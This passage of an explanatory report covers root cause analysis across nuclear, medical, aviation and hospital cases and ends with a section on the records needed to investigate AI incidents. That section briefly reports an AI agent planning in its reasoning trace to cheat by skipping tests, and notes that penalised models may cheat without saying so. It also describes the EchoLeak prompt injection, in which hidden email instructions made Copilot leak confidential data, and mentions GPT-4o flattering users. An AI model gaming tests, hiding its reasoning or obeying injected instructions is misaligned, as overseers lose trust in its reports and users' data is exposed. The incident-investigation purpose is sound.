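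CAST does not rank its findings, and almost any organisation has poor communication somewhere, so comparing cases can help show which findings mattered. By November 2001, every other US plant with a reactor of the same make as Davis-Besse's had found cracked nozzles. These plants used the same alloy and had the same owners' association and regulator, yet none appeared to be heading for similar damage, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This suggests that Davis-Besse's own practices explain much of the difference, though the size and position of its crack may also have mattered.

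### What the reviews blamed

FENOC named four root causes:

- managers had put production before nuclear safety;
- staff had treated symptoms instead of causes;
- engineers had not applied what the plant and the industry already knew about boric acid;
- staff had skipped steps in the procedure for controlling boric acid corrosion.

It also observed that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

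The NRC's task force concluded that the event was preventable and gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it. The NRC, Davis-Besse and the industry had not followed up on experience from other plants, including the cracks found at the French plant Bugey in 1991. Davis-Besse had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together what it knew about the plant. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

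The two reviews agree on most of the facts but differ on where the causes lie. All four root causes FENOC identified were within the plant. The NRC's list includes the NRC itself, partly because its task force had orders to examine the regulator.

### What US nuclear rules require

The basic rule is Criterion XVI in Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires plant owners to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as failures and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, they must also determine its cause, act to prevent it from recurring, and report the cause and the action taken to management. The rule does not prescribe a method or use the term "root cause".

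The NRC adds detail through its *supplemental inspections*. It grades safety problems from green, the least serious, through white and yellow to red. One or two white problems usually lead to an inspection under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 95001* (2026). Inspectors do not repeat the owner's investigation, but they must challenge it. They check that the root cause meets four conditions:

- without it, the problem would not have occurred;
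- correcting it will stop the problem from recurring;
- correcting it will also prevent similar problems;
- the owner can realistically correct it.

The owner should keep asking "why?" until the causes are beyond its control. Lightning that disables a pump is therefore not a root cause, but a failure to protect the pump from it could be. The procedure also lists common mistakes, such as renaming the effect and calling it a cause, or treating a broken rule as a cause. FENOC's fourth root cause, the skipped steps, comes close to the second mistake because it does not explain why staff skipped them.

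Inspectors also check two reviews that extend beyond the failed part. An *extent of condition* review is a search for the same defect elsewhere. An *extent of cause* review is a search for other harm the root cause may have done, perhaps through quite different defects. If a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position because of a confusing labelling system, the first review covers the positions of other valves, and the second covers everything else that uses those labels, such as the fire sprinklers.

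One review at Davis-Besse was too narrow. Two months after the plant shut down over the corroded valve nuts in 1998, staff found a leak on another valve and planned to deal only with that leak. They checked the bolts under the insulation only after an NRC inspector prompted them, and found a further leak around three-quarters of the joint. Inspectors can also be too lenient. After an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from a plant in Washington State, inspectors accepted the owner's extent of condition review even though they knew of other weaknesses that had contributed. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) found no rationale for accepting the review.

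For more serious or numerous problems, the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 95002* (2021) has inspectors independently assess the extent of condition and extent of cause. Their independence matters because the owner has a reason to keep both reviews small, since a wide review costs more and may keep the reactor shut down.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Criterion XVI remains in force, but the NRC now checks less of what plant owners do under it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations. According to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, inspectors since 18 May 2026 no longer report every shortcoming in a plant's performance as a finding, and the Commission has approved a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources.

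Since 1 July 2026, a white finding that the owner identified itself no longer leads to a 95001 inspection. Inspectors instead follow it up as one of seven to nine issues they select at each site every year. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71152* (2026) allows 90 to 110 hours for all of these, about 12 hours each, whereas a 95001 inspection of one white issue takes 16 to 40 hours. The change gives owners a reason to look for their own problems, but inspectors will probably scrutinise their analysis less. At Davis-Besse, staff often noticed and recorded problems but did not analyse them well.

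In July 2026, the NRC proposed an Appendix T that owners of some new reactors could choose in place of Appendix B. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) explains that only plants repeating an earlier design without changing its safety equipment would qualify. The committee considers the new appendix an adequate substitute for such plants. The appendix could also end NRC oversight of some suppliers, so an owner would have to rely more on its own checks if a purchased part turned out to be defective. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

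### Checking a whole fleet: the French cracks

In October 2021, the French electricity company EDF found signs of cracking near welds in the emergency cooling pipes of its Civaux 1 reactor. Inspectors had been looking for damage from repeated heating and cooling. Laboratories examined pieces cut from the pipes and found stress corrosion, which engineers had not expected in this type of stainless steel. EDF then had to carry out a nationwide extent of condition review to check whether other reactors had the same problem.

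EDF shut down the three other reactors of the same design. It then found similar cracks at Penly 1, which has an older design, so it could no longer limit the review to that design. It re-examined earlier ultrasonic records for its 56 reactors and removed pipe sections from some reactors for laboratory tests. In spring 2022, 12 reactors were out of service for checks or repairs related to the cracks.

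The investigation pointed to the layout of the pipes. In some layouts, hot and cold water can settle in layers, which puts extra stress on the metal. EDF concentrated on 16 reactors of its two newest designs in service, which it judged to be the most exposed.

In early 2023, EDF found a crack at a pipe weld in the Penly 1 reactor. The crack was 155 mm long and up to 23 mm deep, in a wall 27 mm thick. EDF had considered this weld unlikely to crack because of the pipe's layout. That reasoning was incomplete because builders had repaired the weld twice during construction, which had probably left additional stress in the metal. EDF then identified about 320 repaired welds across the fleet and planned to check more than 90% of them by the end of March 2024.

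An extent of condition review therefore depends on the current theory of the cause. While EDF blamed the layout, it concentrated its inspections on pipes with that layout, and the few clean results from other pipes could not rule out another cause of the same defect. Even 60 clean welds chosen at random would be consistent with cracks in up to 5% of the rest, by the 3/*n* rule. Including some units that should be safe under the theory helps, because a defect in one of them shows that the theory is incomplete.

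### Is there such a thing as a root cause?

Some safety researchers reject the term "root cause". Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents need several failures together, so it is a mistake to single one out. He thought people do so because they want something specific to blame. Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues, in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), criticise hospitals for looking for one cause, or a few, along a simple timeline. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that older tools such as fault trees rely on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete.

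Hindsight is one of their main concerns. After an accident, investigators know which of a thousand reports mattered, so the staff who overlooked it seem careless. At Davis-Besse, this objection is only partly right, because some of the evidence against the explanations was available at the time. In 1996, an engineer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the deposits came from the joints or from a nozzle. Hindsight can still exaggerate how easily staff could have put all the signs together, and FENOC itself said it was unclear whether doing so would have revealed the damage in time. In 2007, FENOC had to tell the NRC that it did not endorse every part of a later report by consultants, and that it still believed cleaning the head could have exposed the leak before the 2000 refuelling.

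Critics also object that the point at which an analysis stops is arbitrary. In *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, safety engineer John Thomas uses the example of a DC-10 airliner that lost a cargo door in 1972. Part of the floor collapsed and cut the control cables. Thomas asks whether there is one correct root cause. An engineer could choose the door latch, the floor or the decision to run all the cables under it, and changing any of them might have prevented the emergency.

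A related objection is that the method shapes the findings. Investigators who use barrier analysis find failed barriers, and those who use CAST find inadequate control. If a hospital's form has a box for "training", some investigators will fill it in and recommend more training.

Defenders can reply that root cause analysis need not look for a single cause. The NRC's procedure allows several root causes, requires owners to address contributing factors and calls for their reasons for rejecting other explanations. It also recommends combining methods for complex problems. An investigation has to stop somewhere, and if the aim is to prevent a recurrence, it is sensible to stop at causes that somebody can change. Without a stopping point, a plant could keep studying its culture while a cracked nozzle leaked. A named cause also gives regulators something to check and managers something to fix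 by a deadline.

This reply shows that the term is useful, but not that every accident has one true root cause. The NRC's fourth condition also remains a problem. If a root cause must be something the owner can correct, the owner's investigators will tend to look only at causes within the plant. At Davis-Besse, they would have left out the NRC's decision to relax the rules on leak detectors and the owners' association's failure to check its assumption about inspections. Investigators can deal with this by stating where they stopped and why, and by reporting causes outside their control to someone who can act on them. For serious events, a separate team needs to examine the regulator and the industry, as the NRC's task force did.

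## Choosing a corrective action and checking that it works

Engineers can usually deal with a known cause in several ways. After British Airways flight 38, the redesigned heat exchanger removed the defect, the burst of thrust before descent prevented the trigger, and reducing an unresponsive engine to idle limited the harm. A warning alone is the weakest kind of fix because it works only if somebody notices it, understands it and does the right thing in time.

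A fix that removes the defect is usually best, but it may take months to design and can introduce new defects. Regulators therefore often order a weaker interim measure first. They then have to judge how long that measure can keep the risk acceptable.

### Strong and weak actions

Hospitals use a ranking of corrective actions that the US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up in 2001, modeled on a similar ranking for workplace safety. It appears in the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015).

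| Strength | Kinds of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to buildings; devices tested with their users; designs that allow only the correct action; simpler or standardised processes; direct involvement of leaders | Tubing that does not fit the wrong machine |
| Intermediate | Redundancy; more staff; software changes; fewer distractions; training in a simulator; checklists | Two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently |
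| Weaker | Double checks; warnings; new policies; ordinary training | One person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation |

Corrective actions rank higher the less they rely on people remembering to do something correctly. Training ranks low because teaching one nurse does not help the next nurse in the same situation, and staff leave. Two independent calculations rank above a review because a reviewer who sees the first answer may repeat the same mistake.

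Under the guidance, every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. Each action should have a deadline and one named person, not a committee, responsible for it. Weaker actions are often necessary too, but the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, warns in its *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* that they are unlikely to be enough alone.

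The table is a guide to how long an action is likely to last, but it can mislead outside hospitals. It puts all software changes in the middle group, using computer alerts about drug interactions as the example. In an aircraft, a software change may remove the defect completely. Even a strong action achieves nothing if it addresses the wrong cause.

### The procedure for medical devices

Makers of medical devices must by law follow a procedure called *corrective and preventive action*, or CAPA. Under the rules, a *correction* fixes only the existing fault, for example by repairing a faulty pump. A corrective action removes the cause so the fault does not return. A preventive action removes a cause that could produce a fault but has not yet done so.

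Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied its Quality Management System Regulation, which adopts the international standard ISO 13485. Suppose nurses complain that an infusion pump sometimes restarts at the wrong rate after a battery change. Under the standard, the manufacturer has to:

1. review the complaints and other evidence of the fault;
2. determine the cause, for example software that reloads an old setting;
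3. decide whether it needs to act to stop the fault from recurring;
4. plan, document and carry out the action, here a software change and new instructions;
5. verify that the change does not make the pump less safe or break another rule, for instance by delaying an alarm;
6. review whether the action worked.

The manufacturer must act without undue delay and with effort proportionate to the harm the fault could do. Preventive action follows a similar sequence. An example would be changing another pump model that uses the same software but has produced no complaints.

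The previous US regulation, in force since 1997, already required most of this. It covered corrective and preventive action in one section, while the standard treats them separately. It also required companies to confirm in one step that an action was effective and did not harm the device, while the standard uses two steps. The change matters less to companies that already followed ISO 13485 to sell in other countries. But FDA inspectors can now ask to see internal audits and management reviews, which the old regulation largely shielded from them and which can show whether managers knew that a fix had failed.

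The steps after step 2 depend on having found the right cause. Otherwise, a manufacturer can formally complete all six steps and still repair a part that had nothing to do with the injuries.

### Therac-25: repairing the wrong part

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong because the equipment in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam, and three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Similar machines had used electrical and mechanical interlocks to stop treatment if the turntable was in the wrong place, but the Therac-25 used software for many of these checks.

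On 26 July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice because harmless stoppages were common. After four more attempts, the machine shut down. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single dose.

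*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL looked for the cause of a failure that its engineers could not reproduce. The engineers suspected that one of the turntable switches had briefly failed. They wired in the errors they thought must have occurred and found that a single wrong signal could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and that a locking pin could engage when the turntable was far out of place. AECL changed the design so that the computer could still work out the position if one switch failed.

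AECL then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause, and its quality manager later testified that tests of the switch had been inconclusive. The experiment had shown that a switch failure could confuse the computer, but not that one had done so in Hamilton.

The claimed improvement would have been implausible even if a switch had been to blame. If switches caused 90% of the overdose risk and software caused the other 10%, eliminating switch failures would make the machine only ten times safer. A 100,000-fold improvement is possible only if all other causes together account for less than 1/100,000 of the original risk. *The Therac-25 Incidents* suggests that AECL may have multiplied the failure probabilities of the switch and other safeguards as if they were independent,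 and left out the software.

Four more overdoses followed:

| Date | Place | What AECL did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Told the clinic that an overdose was impossible, citing the safety gain |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Acknowledged a software problem |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Announced further changes |

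After the first Tyler overdose, nobody found an electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. The second overdose came four days later. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the malfunction. If the operator corrected the type of treatment quickly enough, part of the software did not register the change. As a first remedy, AECL had hospitals disable the key that moved the cursor back up the screen, which blocked one trigger but left the defect in place.

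The second Yakima overdose had a different software cause. A counter went back to zero on every 256th pass through part of the program, and the program then skipped a check of the turntable's position. Disabling a key could not prevent this. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose as well.

FDA staff concluded that they could not find every way the Therac-25's software might fail. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the agency decided that it could not rely on software alone to keep the machine safe. AECL revised its corrective action plan five times before the FDA's final review. The plan came to include hardware protection, such as a separate sensor for the turntable's position. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended that sensor in September 1985, before the four later overdoses. The sensor can detect a turntable in the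 wrong place whether a switch or the software is at fault, so it would have been a sensible choice while the cause was still uncertain.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, investigators identified the main technical problem within days. The difficult decision was whether to let the fleet keep flying until Boeing fixed the problem.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, these engines would have made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a false high reading from that sensor made it push the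 nose down when it should not have. Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would push again five seconds after they released the switch.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself, which included switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. The FAA meant this as an interim measure and told Boeing to change the software.

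The directive left the defect in place and relied on pilots to limit the harm. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced the same failure, switched off the motor and landed safely. The FAA (2020) explains that it inferred from this that an average crew with no prior knowledge could do the same. But the inference relied on one success, against one fatal failure, and the successful crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

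The directive did not mention MCAS. In written answers after a December 2019 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the FAA said that the name did not appear in pilots' manuals, so using it might have confused crews in an emergency. This is a reasonable argument for leaving MCAS out of a checklist, but a weaker one for leaving it out of the background explanation, since pilots who knew that the system would push the nose down again after five seconds might have recognised the failure sooner.

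### The December 2018 risk analysis

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated the risk with TARAM, the agency's method for airliners. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation. They projected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life if the software was not changed, according to The Columbian. The projected number of crashes was 770 times the guideline of 0.02.

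The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which works out to about one crash every two years. Good Morning America gives it as about 45 years, or one crash every three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the meantime.

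The projection of 15 crashes described a future in which nobody ever changed MCAS. To judge the decision, one needs the risk over the months until the fix, when the fleet was still small. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, 15.4 crashes come to one in about 9,400 aircraft-years. Some 300 aircraft flying for eight months add up to 200 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes before July was therefore

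200/9,400 ≈ 0.02

or about a 1 in 50 chance of a crash. At 190 deaths per crash, this is an average of four deaths, or 2.7 with a fleet life of 45 years. The National Academies list the FAA's guideline for the period while operators are carrying out a fix as no more than three. By this rough estimate, the decision was close to the limit of what the agency's own method allowed.

But the estimate is proportional to the assumed share of crews who fail. If half of them failed rather than 1 in 100, the expected number of crashes before July would be about one. The evidence available in December gave little support to the 1% figure. MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights, one of which crashed. If crews failed only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be 2%.

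Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, made a similar comparison at the hearing. It is not entirely fair, because neither Lion Air crew had seen the directive. Other crews may also have recovered without reporting it. Still, two flights could not justify a failure rate as low as 1%, and the committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator.

On 10 March 2019, 14 weeks after the analysis, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that turning the stabiliser by hand was very difficult. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes.

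### Criticism of the method and the FAA's defence

In 2022 the National Academies published a review of TARAM that Congress had ordered. The FAA declined to discuss its MAX analysis with the reviewers, so they could judge only the method. They found that TARAM treated uncertainty weakly, that the FAA had not updated the handbook for a decade, and that a retirement had left the agency with only one recognised expert on the method.

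The Columbian reports that the review's 13 recommendations include independent checks of analyses after significant incidents, more trained staff and research into how often crews make errors under different conditions. The crew error rate was the number that mattered most for the MAX. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told the newspaper that he once needed such a rate for another aircraft. The pilots he asked gave very different answers, and he settled on 1 in 100.

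The National Academies thought the FAA's head should remain free to decide whether to ground aircraft, rather than be bound by a fixed threshold, but that he and his senior staff must know and understand the results of the analysis. This apparently did not happen after the Lion Air crash. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

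Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision at the hearing, saying that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" (Aerospace America, 2019). The FAA added in written answers that the directive and the work on new software had both begun before the analysis, and that TARAM is only one of the tools its review board uses. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis was consistent with the FAA's.

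The defence is correct that the FAA never chose to accept 15 crashes, but it does not explain why the agency trusted the 1% figure. Boeing's agreement is weak support if Boeing made the same assumption. Dickson also said that the FAA had not known the root cause at the time. The committee objected that the FAA, by its own written account, had known after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down. A complete explanation took another year, but the FAA did not need one to see that the interim measure depended on pilots.

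### How long a fix must run without failure

The 3/*n* rule also sets the length of an effectiveness check. If failures occurred at an average rate *λ* before the fix, the time without failure that gives 95% confidence that the rate has fallen is

*T* = 3/*λ*

If a failure used to happen once a year, it takes three years without one to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all, and 30 years to be as confident that it has fallen to a tenth of its old value.

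If a full-sized Boeing 737 MAX fleet had one crash every two to three years, checking a fix by watching for further crashes would take six to nine years. If the fix did not work, about three more aircraft would crash in that time. The same check is quick when failures are frequent. For example, Waymo learned within weeks that a software update had not stopped its driverless cars from illegally passing school buses.

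A single recurrence does not prove that a fix is useless, but it lengthens the check:

| Failures since the fix | Failures expected at the old rate before the fall is convincing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |

If the old rate was one failure a year, the right-hand column also gives the number of years to wait. These figures assume that the old rate is known, but after only one or two failures, both the rate and the waiting time are very uncertain.

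Investigations also tend to start after an unusually bad period, which makes almost any fix look effective. For example, a hospital ward that averages four falls a month will, by chance alone, have a month with nine or more about once in four years. If managers respond by putting up a poster about falls, there is a 98% chance that the next month will be better even if the poster has no effect. They should compare the new figures with the long-run average instead of with the bad month.

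The RCA2 guidance separates *process measures*, which show whether people carried out the action, from *outcome measures*, which show whether harm fell. For a new system that prompts staff to clean their hands, the guidance suggests observing 100 encounters with patients and expecting 95% compliance. Its outcome measure is a 20% drop in infections passed on by staff. Checking compliance takes a week, but checking infections needs far more data, because a fall from 100 infections to 80 could easily happen by chance. A hospital would need about 350 infections in the earlier period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% drop.

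The American Society for Health Care Risk Management's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days and an audit to confirm that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months. That is long enough to see whether a new habit has lasted, but too short to see whether a rare accident has become rarer. If an event used to happen once every two years on average, there is a 47% chance of 18 months without one even if the corrective action had no effect.

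### Testing the mechanism instead

When service experience would take too long, engineers have to create the conditions of the failure on purpose and check that the fix works. For the MAX, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure should no longer depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing made several changes to meet this requirement:

| Change | Effect on the failure |
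|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Removes the reliance on one sensor |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high | Limits the harm |
| MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone | Limits the harm |
| Two flight control computers check each other's stabiliser commands | Stops false commands from other causes |
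| Workshops check repaired sensors independently | Makes a false reading less likely |
| Pilots get a working alert when the sensors disagree, eight new or revised procedures and more training | Warns people |

These changes work better together than any one alone. If both sensors froze at the same wrong angle, comparing their readings would not reveal the fault, but the limits on MCAS would still leave the pilots in control.

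Boeing added the cross-check between the computers to its original plan after the FAA's test pilots found further problems. Earl Lawrence, then head of aircraft certification at the FAA, told the House hearing that they found these problems in 2019. The test pilots had examined a rare computer fault that could also move the stabiliser and that a crew would have had to correct quickly. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records several rounds of failure tests on the resulting two-computer design. If the FAA had tested only whether the new software prevented a repeat of the Lion Air crash, this fault would have stayed in the aircraft.

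The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests and carried out about 50 hours of its own. The tests were informative because engineers fed in false sensor readings and simulated broken chips. In ordinary operation, 4,000 hours without a failure would show only that failures occur less than about once in 1,300 hours, which is too weak a guarantee for an airliner.

Engineers can test a fix against the failure mechanism only if they know the mechanism. AECL could have tested its new switch arrangement perfectly and learned nothing about the software. Such a test also covers only the failures that engineers think of, so they still need to watch fleet data after the fix.

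### Does root cause analysis prevent recurrence in hospitals?

Hospitals have carried out thousands of root cause analyses since the 1990s, but few studies have measured whether the same accidents became rarer afterward. Most studies have looked at what the investigators recommended.

Peter Hibbert and colleagues, in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), examined all 227 analyses of the most serious events in public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria from 2010 to 2015. An expert graded the 1,137 recommendations on the Veterans Affairs scale and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

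Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 302 analyses conducted over eight years at a large American teaching hospital (*Our current approach to root cause analysis*, 2017). Training was the most common type of solution, at 20%, followed by process changes, at just under 20%, and reminders of existing policy, at 15%. Several types of event recurred during that period despite repeated analyses.

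Neither study had a comparison group, so neither can show how many events would have occurred without the analyses. A repeated event may also have had a different cause. The grades measure how strong an action should be in theory, and Hibbert's team did not observe whether strong recommendations prevented more harm than weak ones.

Jimmy Martin-Delgado and colleagues reviewed 21 studies in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (2020), and only two could show to some extent that root cause analysis had made patients safer. Ten identified the recommendations as the method's main weakness. This is poor support for a practice that takes so much staff time, but it mostly reflects a lack of good measurements and doesn't prove that the method fails.

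A single hospital can rarely produce better evidence, because its worst accidents are too infrequent. An event that occurs once in ten years at one hospital occurs about ten times a year across 100 similar hospitals. If all 100 adopted the same fix and it halved the rate, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from two years of shared records, while one hospital would need 200 years of records for the same chance.

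## Keeping the records an AI investigation needs

The investigators of British Airways flight 38 lacked about 45 seconds of valve data, but they still had the aircraft to examine. When an AI system gives a harmful answer, there is usually no physical evidence, so investigators depend on what its provider and operator had stored. By the time somebody complains, the provider may have replaced the model, edited its instructions and deleted the conversation.

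### What to store

A language model's answer depends partly on chance. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and software picks one using a random number. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks unlikely ones. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called the *seed*. The same model, input, settings and seed should therefore give the same answer, although small differences in hardware arithmetic can still change it. Without the seed, investigators can only repeat the request until the harmful answer reappears. If that answer appears on average once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

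Each record helps to rule out a different cause:

| Record | Possible cause that it lets investigators check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The model changed between the failure and the test |
| Standing instructions | The operator's own instructions produced the behaviour |
| Full input, including documents, web pages and stored memory | Information was missing or false, or an outsider had hidden instructions in it |
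| Seed and sampling settings | The answer was a rare draw and not the model's usual one |
| Tool calls and their results | A tool returned wrong data or did not respond |
| Versions and logs of the surrounding software | A filter or other code altered the text on its way to or from the model |

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in Grok's standing instructions. Anyone with a dated copy of those instructions could have checked that explanation without studying the model's weights.

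Providers also need a log of changes that looked harmless. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial alone, had together caused the problem.

### A framework for incidents with AI agents

An *AI agent* carries out tasks on its own by using tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment account. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

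- *System factors* are the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, its standing instructions and the surrounding software.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a tool that is unavailable or a web page with false information.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

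Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain, closest to the harm, and the other two groups give rise to them.

To find system factors, investigators need the standing instructions, technical documentation, change logs and logs from the surrounding software. For contextual factors, they need the user's request, everything the agent read, and details of each tool, including its version, permissions, errors and state before and after use. The evidence for cognitive errors is mainly the agent's responses, actions and *reasoning trace*, the text in which many models work through a problem before acting.

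Reasoning traces can show what a model planned to do. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But a trace does not always reflect the process that produced the answer, and penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to cheat without mentioning it. Traces are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which investigators still have to test by running the incident again.

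Without such records, an investigation stops before it finds the cause. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft applied a fix for the flaw, known as EchoLeak. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had told them apart but followed the hidden ones anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

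Cognitive error is the framework's weakest category. "The agent misunderstood the request" may only rename the failure, a mistake the NRC warns its inspectors about. Such a finding becomes useful when it leads investigators to ask which system or contextual factor made the misunderstanding likely.

### An invented incident

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI agent to order 20 boxes of an emergency drug. The agent orders 20 single vials, and two days later a ward runs out. There are three obvious explanations:

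- the supplier's website did not state the unit (a contextual factor);
- the surrounding software removed the unit before the text reached the model (a system factor);
- the model received the unit and ignored it (a cognitive error).

The tool log contains the website's full reply, including the words "sold by the vial", which rules out the first explanation. A second log holds the text that the software passed to the model. That text stops after 500 characters, just before the unit. According to the change log, engineers introduced this limit eight days earlier to save money.

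The investigators then repeat the request 100 times with the shortened reply and 100 times with the full one. They keep the model version and settings the same and use a new seed each time. The wrong order appears 93 times with the shortened reply and never with the full one. This is strong evidence that the 500-character limit caused the error, although by the 3/*n* rule the model could still make the mistake up to 3% of the time with the full reply. The model also contributed, because it placed an order without knowing the unit when it could have asked. To determine the extent of condition, the hospital has to check every order from the past eight days.

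If the hospital had stored only the website's reply and the final order, the model would have appeared to be at fault. Staff might then have added a standing instruction to check the unit, which the model could not have followed because it never received the unit.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. One applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions or medical devices. The other applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

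The reporting duty for high-risk systems, in *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but has probably had little practical effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, left Article 73 alone but postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the reporting duty as already in force for some of those products, but a provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies. Most systems already on the market when the postponed sections take effect will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

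The duty for general-purpose models has more force. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers must update their first report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

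California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. The three duties compare as follows:

| Duty | Deadline for the first report | Information about causes | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | What went wrong and the likely cause; root causes can wait for the final report | Not covered |
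| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | As above, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Some security breaches, such as theft of a model's weights |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short description and the reasons the event qualifies | Some deception by a model |

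New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues note that its amended version adopts California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

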